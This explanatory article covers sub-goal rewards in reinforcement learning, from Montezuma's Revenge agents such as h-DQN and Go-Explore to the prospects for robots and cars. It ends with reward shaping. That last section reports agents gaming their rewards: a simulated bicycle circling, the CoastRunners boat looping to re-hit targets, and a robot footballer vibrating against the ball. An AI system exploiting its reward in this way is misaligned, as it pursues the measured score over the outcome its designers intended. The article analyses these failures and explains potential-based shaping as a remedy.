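# Rewarding sub-goals in autonomous vehicles and robotic assistants: from games to real-world control

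## The claim that sub-goal rewards would carry over from games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. When a long task gives a reward only at its end, agents learn slowly or not at all, so developers often reward intermediate steps as well. In early 2019, RMIT University in Melbourne announced an agent that rewarded itself for reaching sub-goals it had identified without human help. The agent played Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game set in a labyrinth of chambers full of traps. The university gave "climb that ladder" and "jump over that pit" as examples of sub-goals.

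The news site Verdict quoted Fabio Zambetta, who developed the agent with Michael Dann and John Thangarajah, as saying that "with time, this technology will be valuable to achieve goals in the real world". He had in mind self-driving cars and robotic assistants that recognise natural language, reasoning that the agent copes with ambiguity while choosing among an arbitrary number of actions. Lewis's *Algorithm helps AI triumph in legendary Atari game*, a report for the magazine *Cosmos*, made the narrower suggestion that rewarding sub-goals is the part that could help cars and robots. BBC News' *AI conquers challenge of 1980s platform games* similarly presented Go-Explore, a rival system from Uber, as a step towards robots that find their way better in real environments.

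### What the researchers claimed in their paper

Attention focused on RMIT University's claim that the agent identified sub-goals "10 times faster than Google DeepMind", whose 2015 system had learned dozens of Atari games but never found a path to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Accounts differed on what the agent did faster. Zambetta said it identified relevant tasks roughly ten times faster, Lewis said it completed sub-goals up to ten times faster than other approaches, and Verdict said it mastered the whole game ten times faster.

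It is also unclear what the agent was ten times faster than. GamesBeat's *AI learns how to play Montezuma's Revenge* took the comparison to be with DeepMind's original algorithm. That is the natural reading, but that algorithm never reached the first key, so there is no time to compare. The ratio would make more sense against an agent that did learn sub-goals, such as the one in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), though this is only a guess at what the university meant. That agent worked out its own milestones in the game's first room, two of them at roughly the ladder and the key that earlier researchers had marked by hand.

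The paper behind the announcement makes more modest claims. In the abstract of *Deriving Subgoals Autonomously to Accelerate Learning in Sparse Reward Domains*, Dann, Zambetta and Thangarajah (2019) claim that their way of deriving sub-goals from raw pixels is more efficient than competing methods. But they claim only that the agent's performance in the games is "comparable to that of state-of-the-art methods". They tested their method on three Atari games, not on vehicles or robots.

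Until late 2018, being comparable to the state of the art was a fairly low standard. Stanley and Clune (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported that the best previous algorithm averaged 11,347 points and solved the first level in one of ten tries. Their Go-Explore then reached level 159, according to GamesBeat. RMIT's announcement said its agent finished the game, a claim that does not appear in the abstract. The remark about cars and robots was therefore a forecast based on results in three games.

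### The vocabulary, with a robot and a cup

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and hand it to someone in the next room. Researchers treat this as a sequence of steps. At step t, the robot is in a state s_t, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the arm and cup and whether the door is open. The robot takes an action a_t, perhaps a small turn of the wrist, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. It then receives a reward r_t. A designer might set the reward to 1 when the cup reaches the person's hand and 0 on every other step.

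What the robot learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe it as reflecting the agent's planning horizon. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for delivering a cup at step 100 is worth about 0.37 at the start, and the same reward at step 200 is worth only 0.13, so a faster delivery gives a higher return. With γ at 0.999, the reward at step 200 is still worth 0.82 at the start, so it has much more influence on what the robot learns to do now.

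A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. It is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts to make actions that led to reward more likely. The best policy has the highest expected return. Much of the training may happen in a simulator, a program that computes the next state and the reward for any action, so the robot can practise without moving. For an agent that only plays Montezuma's Revenge, the simulator is the task itself.

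The cup task as described has a sparse reward, because nearly every step gives the robot zero reward. Its sub-goals are intermediate events, such as reaching the counter, grasping the cup or getting through the door. An extra reward of 0.1 for grasping the cup would be a sub-goal bonus.

### Why sparse reward makes learning slow

An untrained agent acts more or less at random and can learn only from rewards it happens to find. Lewis calls this a chicken-and-egg situation because the agent needs to find some reward in order to improve, but won't find any until it has improved.

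Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, show how quickly a reward becomes harder to find as it gets further away. In their toy problem, the agent walks along a cliff, and at each step one of two actions moves it forward while the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. An agent acting at random gets through N steps with probability 1/2^N, so it needs about 2^N attempts to see its first reward, or about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty. With a bonus at the tenth of twenty steps, the agent finds the bonus after about a thousand attempts, and once it can reach that point reliably, it needs roughly another thousand to find the end. This reduction is why sub-goal rewards are attractive, though the toy problem makes them look better than they are, since anyone can see where the halfway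 point of a straight path lies.

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge has the same structure. To reach the key, the agent must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, then jump over a skull and climb a third ladder, and its chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Rewards that rare may be too few to learn from. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a standard algorithm of the time, still consistently scored 0 after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. By Salimans and Chen's rate, random play would have reached the key a hundred times or more in that many frames. Either the agent's play became worse than random early in training (its actions tended to end in near-immediate death), or the rewards it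 received had no lasting effect on its play.

The rarity of rewards is an imperfect guide to a task's difficulty. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states that give more than the usual reward, and call a reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. They built a small map with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and removed up to four of the unrewarded ones. Density rose slightly with each removal, but random exploration reached the exit less often.

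The timing of the reward mattered more. In another of their grid worlds, agents have to block laser beams so that their teammates can pass. The researchers gave a bonus when an agent first crossed a beam, and varied the delay before the bonus from zero to four steps. Reward density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies when the bonus came sooner.

### Policy, reward function and method

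The suggestion that a technique will carry over from games to cars and robots can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The claim could mean that a trained policy carries over, so that the same network with the same weights runs first in a simulator and then on a machine. No one expects a policy trained on Atari games to control a household robot, so the serious version of this claim concerns policies trained in a simulated street or kitchen. Even within the same game, small changes can greatly reduce a policy's performance. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, but its average fell to 10,000 when they made it repeat its previous action with a probability of one in four at every frame. They say that such disturbances also affect human players, though less.

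A designer might instead carry over the reward function, which specifies which events earn a reward and how large each reward is. A bonus for grasping the cup makes sense in both a simulated kitchen and a real one, and the designer could train a new policy in each. But the grasp is harder to detect in the real kitchen, because the simulator stores the cup's position, while a real robot has to infer from a camera or a pressure sensor that its gripper is holding something.

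Zambetta seems to have meant that the method for finding sub-goals would carry over, since Verdict reports his view that the system could take on many tasks outside games if it received raw visual input. On this reading, engineers would run the same procedure on footage from a car or a robot to find sub-goals suited to driving or housework, without reusing anything the agent learned in the game.

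Such methods vary in how well they carry over, even between simulated tasks. Molinghen and Lenaerts used the laser world to test MASER and HAVEN, two programs that look for sub-goals on their own and had beaten simpler algorithms in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. Neither did better than one of those simpler algorithms. The researchers suspect that both programs can exploit a sub-goal only if it already carries some reward. Both succeeded in a version of the task without the unrewarded crossings. By contrast, the method in *DISCOVER* (2025), which selects intermediate goals for the agent, solved sparse-reward tasks on which methods based on curiosity and reward shaping (extra rewards that guide learning) never reached the target in the episodes allowed.

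Whether a robot needs sub-goal rewards after training depends on whether its policy is still learning. Once engineers freeze the network, it chooses actions from observations without using the reward. A robot with a frozen policy doesn't need an instrument in the kitchen to detect whether a grasp qualifies for the bonus, because the bonus affects its behaviour only through what the policy learned in training. Some agents have an upper layer that sets sub-goals and a lower layer that pursues them. Once frozen, these agents must still choose sub-goals in the kitchen, but they don't need rewards for reaching them.

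If the robot keeps learning in the kitchen, something has to measure the reward after every attempt, and any measurement error affects what the robot learns. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a robot's task reward can also lag behind the state it refers to.

### What a game offers and a street or kitchen does not

Games can be restarted effortlessly, and some of the best results on Montezuma's Revenge depend on this. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and began training with the agent a single jump from the key. Once it could reach the key, they moved the starting point back to the ladder, then to the skull, then to the rope. The run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play at sixty frames a second. The version of Go-Explore in *First return, then explore* (2020) likewise restores a saved simulator state before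 it explores further. A real kitchen can't be restored this way. *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that on real tasks the bottleneck is often the wait for a person to put everything back, during which data collection stops entirely. The paper reports that training a second policy to do the resetting reduced the number of manual resets, though the experiments used simulated robots.

Failure in a game is also harmless. An agent can fall off the same ledge a million times, and it learns largely by falling. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that exploratory actions on a physical system are rarely without consequence, so the agent has to explore cautiously and sees only a small part of what could happen. In an earlier paper, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester write that for many applications safety can matter much more than maximising the return.

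The state is also easier to determine in a game than in the real world. A game program holds its exact state in memory, so it can be saved and restored. Atari agents often work from the screen alone, as RMIT's does, but the screen shows the game clearly and without delay. A robot may have to find a cup through glare or behind a kettle, its sensors and motors lag by varying amounts, and the objects it touches do not always react as expected.

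The last difference bears most directly on sub-goal rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rules of the game fix what the key is worth. For the cup, the robot's designer has to set the reward. The designer may care about speed, energy use and wear on the joints, and presumably also about spilling the tea or hitting the cat on the floor, and has to combine all of these into one number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list reward functions that are "unspecified, multi-objective, or risk-sensitive" among their nine obstacles to real-world use.

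Training in a simulated street or kitchen restores the easy restarts, harmless failures and exact state information that games provide. But a simulation differs from the real world, a difference that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the reality gap, and good simulators are rare. The designer of a simulated kitchen still has to write the reward by hand, including any bonus for a sub-goal.

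## How game-playing agents find and reward sub-goals

To reward sub-goals, a designer needs a list of events worth rewarding and a way to detect them. For Montezuma's Revenge, researchers first wrote the list by hand. Later agents derived it from the screen or from a record of the places they had already reached. These methods depend on the game in different ways, so a household robot could use some more easily than others.

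### A hand-made list of objects

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) introduced h-DQN, an agent made of two learners, both versions of DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, DQN. The upper learner, the meta-controller, takes the screen as input and picks a goal, such as a ladder. The lower learner, the controller, takes both the screen and the goal as input and chooses joystick actions until the character reaches the goal or dies. If the character is still alive, the meta-controller picks again. A separate component, the critic, gives the controller a reward of 1 when the character reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

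Each learner maximises its own return. The controller's return is the discounted sum of the critic's 1s and 0s. The meta-controller's return has the same form, but its rewards are the points the game awarded while the controller pursued each goal, and the discount applies once per goal instead of once per step. Distant rewards therefore lose much less value for the meta-controller. At the team's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away loses 95% of its value if discounted at every step, but only 3% if those steps amount to three goals.

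The controller learns only from the critic's rewards and the meta-controller only from the game's score, so the meta-controller is not rewarded for repeatedly choosing a goal that is easy to reach but does not lead to points. Many other agents add the bonus for reaching a sub-goal to the task reward, which can change which behaviour earns the most.

A single network is the controller for every goal and takes the current goal as an input. It needs that input because an agent can't estimate its future sub-goal reward without knowing which sub-goal it is pursuing, as *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning* (2019) explains.

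Kulkarni and colleagues first tried the two-level scheme, without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time. The episode ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it hasn't. Ordinary Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, learned to go straight to the first state for the reward of 0.01. The two-level agent treated every state as a possible goal and averaged 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state one time in five. The two-level agent was still making some of its choices at random.

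For Montezuma's Revenge, the team wrote a custom program that picked out two doors, three ladders and the key in the first room as candidate goals. At first the meta-controller chose among these at random while the controller practised reaching them, and then both learned together. The agent learned to reach easy goals, such as the middle ladder, before the key and the lower ladders. By the end it earned about 400 points per episode, which corresponds to picking up the key (100 points) and opening a door (300). DQN scored 0, and the best earlier system of its kind averaged 4.16.

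This is partly because the list has only six objects. If the controller can already reach any of them, a meta-controller choosing at random will pick a particular ladder, the key and a particular door in the right order about once in 216 attempts. An agent choosing individual joystick movements at random needs vastly more attempts to get the same result.

Most of the knowledge in that list came from the researchers, who decided that objects make good goals and that touching an object counts as reaching it. The agent learned only which objects were worth pursuing. Kulkarni and colleagues say that h-DQN would still need automatic object discovery, a flexible short-term memory and the ability to abandon a goal partway before it could play the whole game. A household robot would need to be able to abandon goals from the start, since someone may pick up the cup the robot is reaching for.

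h-DQN relies on the game for a screen that shows the whole room, a short list of joystick actions and quick restarts after each death. It does not require restoring saved states, or that the same action have the same result every time. In the six-state problem, half of all attempts to move right failed.

### Sub-goals from the screen

Dann and colleagues wanted to do without the hand-made list. In their abstract, they criticize existing agents for relying on either human knowledge of the game or slow automatic methods. Their method works from raw pixels and adds a new scheme of intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself rather than receiving from the game. Lewis reports that Zambetta took the idea for these rewards from Pac-Man and Super Mario and called them "pellet rewards", small rewards along the way that encourage the agent to explore.

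*Deriving Subgoals Using Network Distillation*, a student project by Landi, Jensen and Ljørring at Aalborg University, re-implemented the method and describes it more fully, calling the original Exploration Effort Partition. The method divides the screens the agent has seen into partitions, each with one representative screen, and assigns any new screen to the partition whose representative is nearest. As the agent plays, it keeps track of the screen furthest from all existing representatives. That screen becomes the representative of a new partition at set intervals, which grow longer as partitions accumulate. The agent then earns a small reward for reaching partitions.

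Everything depends on what "nearest" means. Two screens can look almost identical although the character would need a long detour to get from one to the other. The method therefore trains a network, E, that takes an ordered pair of screens and outputs one number for each available action, based on the probabilities of the actions the agent takes between them. The distance between a screen s and a representative p is

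d(s, p) = max over q of max( ‖E(q, s) − E(q, p)‖, ‖E(s, q) − E(p, q)‖ )

where q runs over all the representatives. The first term compares the journeys from q to s and from q to p, and the second compares the journeys back. Two screens are close if this comparison comes out similar for every q, much as two houses are probably neighbours if the directions to and from every landmark in town are nearly the same for both.

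The agent also stores the set of partitions it has visited in the episode and clears the set when the episode ends. Presumably this lets it reward each partition only once per episode. Otherwise an agent could keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth across a boundary.

Landi and colleagues ran their copy on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Freeway, where rewards are sparse, and on two games with frequent rewards. They describe their scores as low compared with RMIT's. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a single key is worth 100 points, the average stayed at or below about 25 over ten million steps. Their project is useful for understanding the mechanism but provides little evidence of how well RMIT's agent played. The low scores suggest that the method is hard to reproduce, at least for a small team with limited hardware.

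Better sub-goals may not produce better play. *Exploration in Sparse Reward Games Examining and improving Exploration Effort Partitioning* (van 't Hof, 2018), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, studies what appears from its name to be the same method. Tighter conditions on how far apart sub-goals must be and how often the agent visits them improved the quality of the sub-goals but not the agent's performance. Changing how the agent represented the intrinsic reward for reaching sub-goals did improve performance.

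This approach needs no saved states, but it depends heavily on the action set being small. The network outputs one number per action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. A robot arm's joints can each turn by any amount, so an engineer would have to divide its movements into a manageable number of actions or find another measure of distance. The method also assumes that the screen is enough to identify where the agent is. A camera image often isn't enough to locate a moving robot, because two rooms may look alike.

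### Paying for novelty

An agent can also do without a list of sub-goals and reward itself for reaching anything unfamiliar. In the simplest version, it counts its visits to each state and adds a bonus such as

β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Counting fails when almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how familiar a screen is. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the effect of novelty rewards on one agent, which after a few episodes started heading in the opposite direction and explored further.

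In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained a model to find the parts of the screen that the agent controls, and used those parts in counting visits. They reported more than 11,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above h-DQN's 400, without human demonstrations or a hand-made list of objects such as ladders.

Random network distillation measures novelty with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent has seen. The squared difference between their outputs tends to be small for familiar screens and large for new ones, so it can serve as a bonus. Landi and colleagues tried this method in place of RMIT's distance measure, which they had found slow to compute. It nearly halved the training time, but scores fell in Venture and Battlezone.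 In Venture, the agent entered more rooms but explored each one less thoroughly, and the points were inside the rooms.

The agent had a worse problem in Robot Tank, a shooting game whose screen fills with visual noise just before the player dies. The network scored this noise as novel, and about 90% of the partitions the agent created were variations on this scene. The agent earned its bonus for reaching moments when death was already unavoidable. Researchers call the general weakness the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stops in front of a television showing static because every frame is new. Streets and kitchens are full of similar distractions, including rain on the lens, moving leaves and televisions.

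### Returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* attributes much of the difficulty of exploration to two failures, detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent loses track of a promising area, which can happen when it has used up the novelty bonuses on the way there and no longer has a reason to go back. In derailment, the agent heads back, but the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course before it arrives. For example, an agent that must cross a narrow ledge to reach unexplored rooms will keep falling off if it takes random actions on the ledge.

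Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeats the following loop:

1. It selects a situation from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
2. It returns there by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from that point, in Atari by taking 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
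4. It adds anything new to the archive, and replaces an old entry when it finds a shorter or higher-scoring route to the same place.

Storing every distinct screen would overwhelm the archive, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. In the version that uses no knowledge of the game, it shrinks each screen to a small, coarse greyscale image, and screens that come out identical share a cell. If the image is too detailed, nearly every frame gets its own cell. If it is too coarse, everything falls into one. The program periodically searches for settings that maximise

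O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

on a sample of recent frames. Here n is the number of cells the settings produce, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames spread across the cells, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The score is highest when the frames fill about T cells in equal shares.

These cells work as sub-goals because the agent goes to them and continues from there, but when Go-Explore restores saved states, it gives no reward for reaching a cell. At this stage the program only collects sequences of actions and does not learn a policy. A sequence that worked once may fail if anything in the game changes, so a second phase trains a neural network on the best sequences. It uses an adapted form of Salimans and Chen's method, which starts the agent near the end of a demonstration and works backwards. The game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions during this training and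 in the final tests, a condition that Salimans and Chen's own agent had handled badly.

*First return, then explore* gives the following mean scores.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens, restored states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge, restored states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
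| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge, learned return | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Game knowledge means that a cell records the character's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys the character holds. With that information, the average score was above the human world record of 1.2 million, and only a time limit on each game kept it from going higher. The forty-fold improvement over shrunken screens came from a person telling the program which features of the game matter, as h-DQN's designers did with ladders and keys. Irpan (2018), writing about the first version of Go-Explore, made a similar criticism of the 2,000,000 points its developers advertised. He objected only very mildly to the shrunken screens, which had reached 35,000 points, about three times the previous best.

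### Go-Explore without restored states

The last row of the table shows the results without state restoration. In this version, a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has to play its way back to the chosen cell. Because such networks struggle to reach distant goals, this one learned to follow the sequence of cells that had led to the target before. It also learned by imitating its own rare successes. This makes Go-Explore more like h-DQN, since the network receives a nearby goal, reaches it and then receives the next.

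The version that learned to return to earlier states scored about one-eighteenth as much in Montezuma's Revenge as the version that restored them, and about one-fifth as much in Pitfall. It still scored well above the best earlier algorithm and the average human in both games. Having to learn returns explains only part of the drop in Montezuma's Revenge, because the version with restored states also used extra knowledge of the game to choose where to return. For example, it favored cells where the character held more keys, and its chance of picking a cell fell by a factor of ten for each level the cell was behind the furthest level reached. The scores of the version with learned returns were still rising when training stopped.

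Learning to return also helped the program explore, because it could give the trained network a neighbouring or randomly chosen cell as a goal. The network eventually discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions did from the same starting points, since a skill it had learned at one obstacle could help at the next.

### A simulated arm and four shelves

The Go-Explore team also tested the version that restores saved states on a task closer to housework. A simulated robot arm with nine independently controlled joints had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object was on the right shelf. Each cell recorded the gripper's position to the nearest half metre, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For the shelves with doors,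 it also recorded the positions of the door and latch.

Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and the networks trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. PPO alone never encountered a reward in a billion frames. The team also trained an agent with a count-based novelty bonus on the same cells. It received intrinsic rewards for touching the object, much like a sub-goal bonus a designer might choose by hand. Despite having 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase, it never learned to grasp reliably and never earned the task reward. *First return, then explore* attributes the failure to derailment.

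This comparison is more informative than the Atari scores for rewarding sub-goals in household robots. In this experiment, rewarding contact with the object led to a grasp only when the agent could also return exactly to the moment of contact and continue from there. However, the experiment covered only one task in one simulator, and a different bonus might have worked better. In some successful sequences, the robot threw the object onto the shelf instead of placing it there, and both earned the same reward.

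### Which sub-goal to try next

Go-Explore chooses which cell to revisit largely by rules of thumb. Newer methods estimate which sub-goal would help most. DISCOVER (2025) favours intermediate goals that lead towards the final one, and it reached targets that curiosity and shaping methods never did. SIERL, from Sotirchos's 2025 master's thesis at Delft, has the agent pick sub-goals at the frontier of what it can already reach, so that they are neither very familiar nor completely new. It ranks candidates by the estimated difficulty of reaching them and of continuing from there to the goal. In the thesis's experiments on sparse-reward tasks, SIERL beat the main competing methods both at the task itself and at reaching arbitrary other states.

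Using the final goal to choose sub-goals may help with a problem Molinghen and Lenaerts found in their laser world. Necessary crossings earned no reward there, and programs designed to find sub-goals did no better than a simpler algorithm. An agent that judges a sub-goal by the reward that followed it has no reason to prefer a necessary step until it has completed the whole sequence at least once.

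The lower ladders in Montezuma's Revenge are unrewarded in the same way, yet h-DQN learned to choose them. The room has only six objects, so random choices led to the key often enough for the meta-controller to learn from the result. A kitchen task may take ten steps, with fifty objects to choose from at each step. Random choices would then produce the right sequence about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. An estimate of how far each sub-goal lies from the target would let the agent learn before its first success, provided that the estimate is accurate enough to be useful in places the agent has not yet visited.

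### What a physical machine can supply

Because a physical machine cannot restore a saved state, *First return, then explore* proposes exploring in a simulator and training a robust policy from the results. A robot could instead learn to return to earlier situations, as in the version without restoration, but each return would take real time. A car that has just missed a gap in traffic can drive back to the same junction, but the traffic will have changed.

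Real-world control is also not deterministic, but Go-Explore needs determinism mainly while it collects action sequences. Its second phase trains a policy to tolerate disturbances. Some sequences may succeed only by luck, and training cannot make those reliable. The version of Go-Explore that learns to return to earlier states can reveal this early, because it has to repeat each success without loading a saved state.

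Roboticists often restrict a robot to a small set of movements, which makes grasping easier to learn but limits what the arm can do. Go-Explore did not need this restriction for its simulated arm. It drew a random value for each of the nine joints, and at each step it had a 90% chance of repeating the previous action. On a real arm, random movements can break things. Penalizing damage is a sensible precaution, but early in training the arm is far more likely to cause damage than to complete the task, so it may learn to stop exploring.

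The amount of practice is less of an obstacle than the Atari figures suggest, at least for the shelf task. Go-Explore's exploration phase used about 20 million frames, which an arm recording ten frames a second would produce in about 23 days of continuous operation. The billion frames on which PPO found nothing would take the same arm more than three years. The 23-day estimate assumes that every return to an earlier state is instantaneous, and it excludes training the final policy.

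The information in the cells is the easiest requirement to meet. A robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles, and a pressure sensor can detect contact with an object. The positions of the object, doors and latches are harder to obtain outside a simulator, but according to *First return, then explore*, earlier work had extracted similar information from camera footage of real robots.

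## When a sub-goal bonus changes what the agent does

Once a robot can detect that its gripper is touching a cup, a designer can give it a bonus for each touch to help it learn to fetch the cup sooner. But the robot may learn to touch the cup repeatedly instead. Bonuses have caused this kind of behaviour since the 1990s, and in 1999 three researchers worked out which bonuses can never cause it.

### A bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that never finished

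Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes the balancing part for readers of a Danish magazine. At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how fast the tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

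Riding to the goal was harder to learn, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 40 metres back, so the agent earned reward during the first half of the lap and lost none of it during the second.

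Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states with the goal at the far end. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, a hundred round trips give as much reward as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can keep making them.

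*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the score does not directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, but its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent's average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

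Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give an example closer to household robotics. A robot footballer that earns a reward for getting the ball may "vibrate" against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. In all three cases the agent can return to an earlier situation with more reward than it had before.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the bonus

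F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

in addition to the task reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent roughly what it gained. This is potential-based shaping.

To see what it does to the return, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_T, discounting each one in the usual way:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

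The first bracket contributes γΦ(s_1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s_1), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state in between, leaving

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, or if the episode goes on forever with bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s_0). The agent cannot change this number because it depends only on the starting state. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount from any given starting state, so the policies that were best without the bonus are still best with it. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal for the same reason.

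The cancellation does not depend on which moves are possible or how likely they are, so the result holds under any dynamics. It also holds for a badly chosen potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to obtain potentials from a model that evaluates images, since the model's errors cannot change which policies are best.

Parr notes that people sometimes leave the γ out of the formula. Without it, an agent that moves to a state with a potential of 1 gains 1 immediately and loses 1 when it leaves on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is discounted to 0.95, so entering and leaving the state gives the agent a net gain of 0.05.

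A more serious mistake is to reward the agent for the potential itself at every step, because the agent can then get more reward by staying in a good state than by finishing the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this method direct reward shaping and compares it with potential-based shaping on a walking humanoid robot.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without the potential form will mislead the agent under some dynamics and some task reward. Roughly, suppose that two routes lead from the same state to the end of the episode, and that the bonuses along them have different discounted totals. Suppose also that the agent must choose between these routes, and that the one with the smaller bonus total earns slightly more task reward. If the difference in task reward is smaller than the difference in bonuses, the agent will choose the wrong route.

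A bonus can avoid changing what the agent does only if its discounted total is the same along every route from a state s to the end. If that total is −Φ(s), the bonus F for a step from s to s' must satisfy F − γΦ(s') = −Φ(s), which rearranges to the potential form, F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task, because the converse assumes that someone may choose the dynamics freely, as the course notes *Inverse RL* point out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows exactly how a game works may therefore have good reason to use a plain bonus, but that reason may no longer apply when the same bonus is used on a street or in a kitchen.

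### The same bonus with a different door

Suppose a robot has just come through a doorway and can reach its goal in five steps. The goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.95, and the designer has added a bonus of 1 for coming through the doorway. The first reward in an episode is undiscounted, so going straight to the goal returns 10 × 0.95⁴, or 8.15.

The robot could also step back out and come in again, earning the bonus on every second step. If it does this forever, its return is

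0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²) = 9.74

The best policy is now to go back and forth through the doorway and never reach the goal.

In a game, the same bonus might be harmless. If the character drops through a trapdoor and can't climb back, the loop is impossible, and the best thing to do after the drop is go to the goal. The bonus and the goal are the same in both cases and only the dynamics differ, so a designer who had tested the bonus in the game would have seen nothing wrong. Progress bonuses in published rewards for simulated driving raise the same concern.

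A potential can replace the plain bonus, with a value of 1 past the doorway and 0 everywhere else, including at the goal. Going back out then subtracts 1 from the reward, and coming in again adds 0.95. Each step that stays inside subtracts 0.05, and the last step into the goal subtracts 1. The returns from just inside the doorway are as follows.

| What the robot does | Task reward only | Plain bonus | Potential |
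|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.15 |
| Goes back and forth forever | 0 | 9.74 | −1 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each entry in the last column is 1 lower than the matching entry in the first, so the goal is still the best option by the same margin as without a bonus. This also holds with a trapdoor in place of the door, or with the goal further away.

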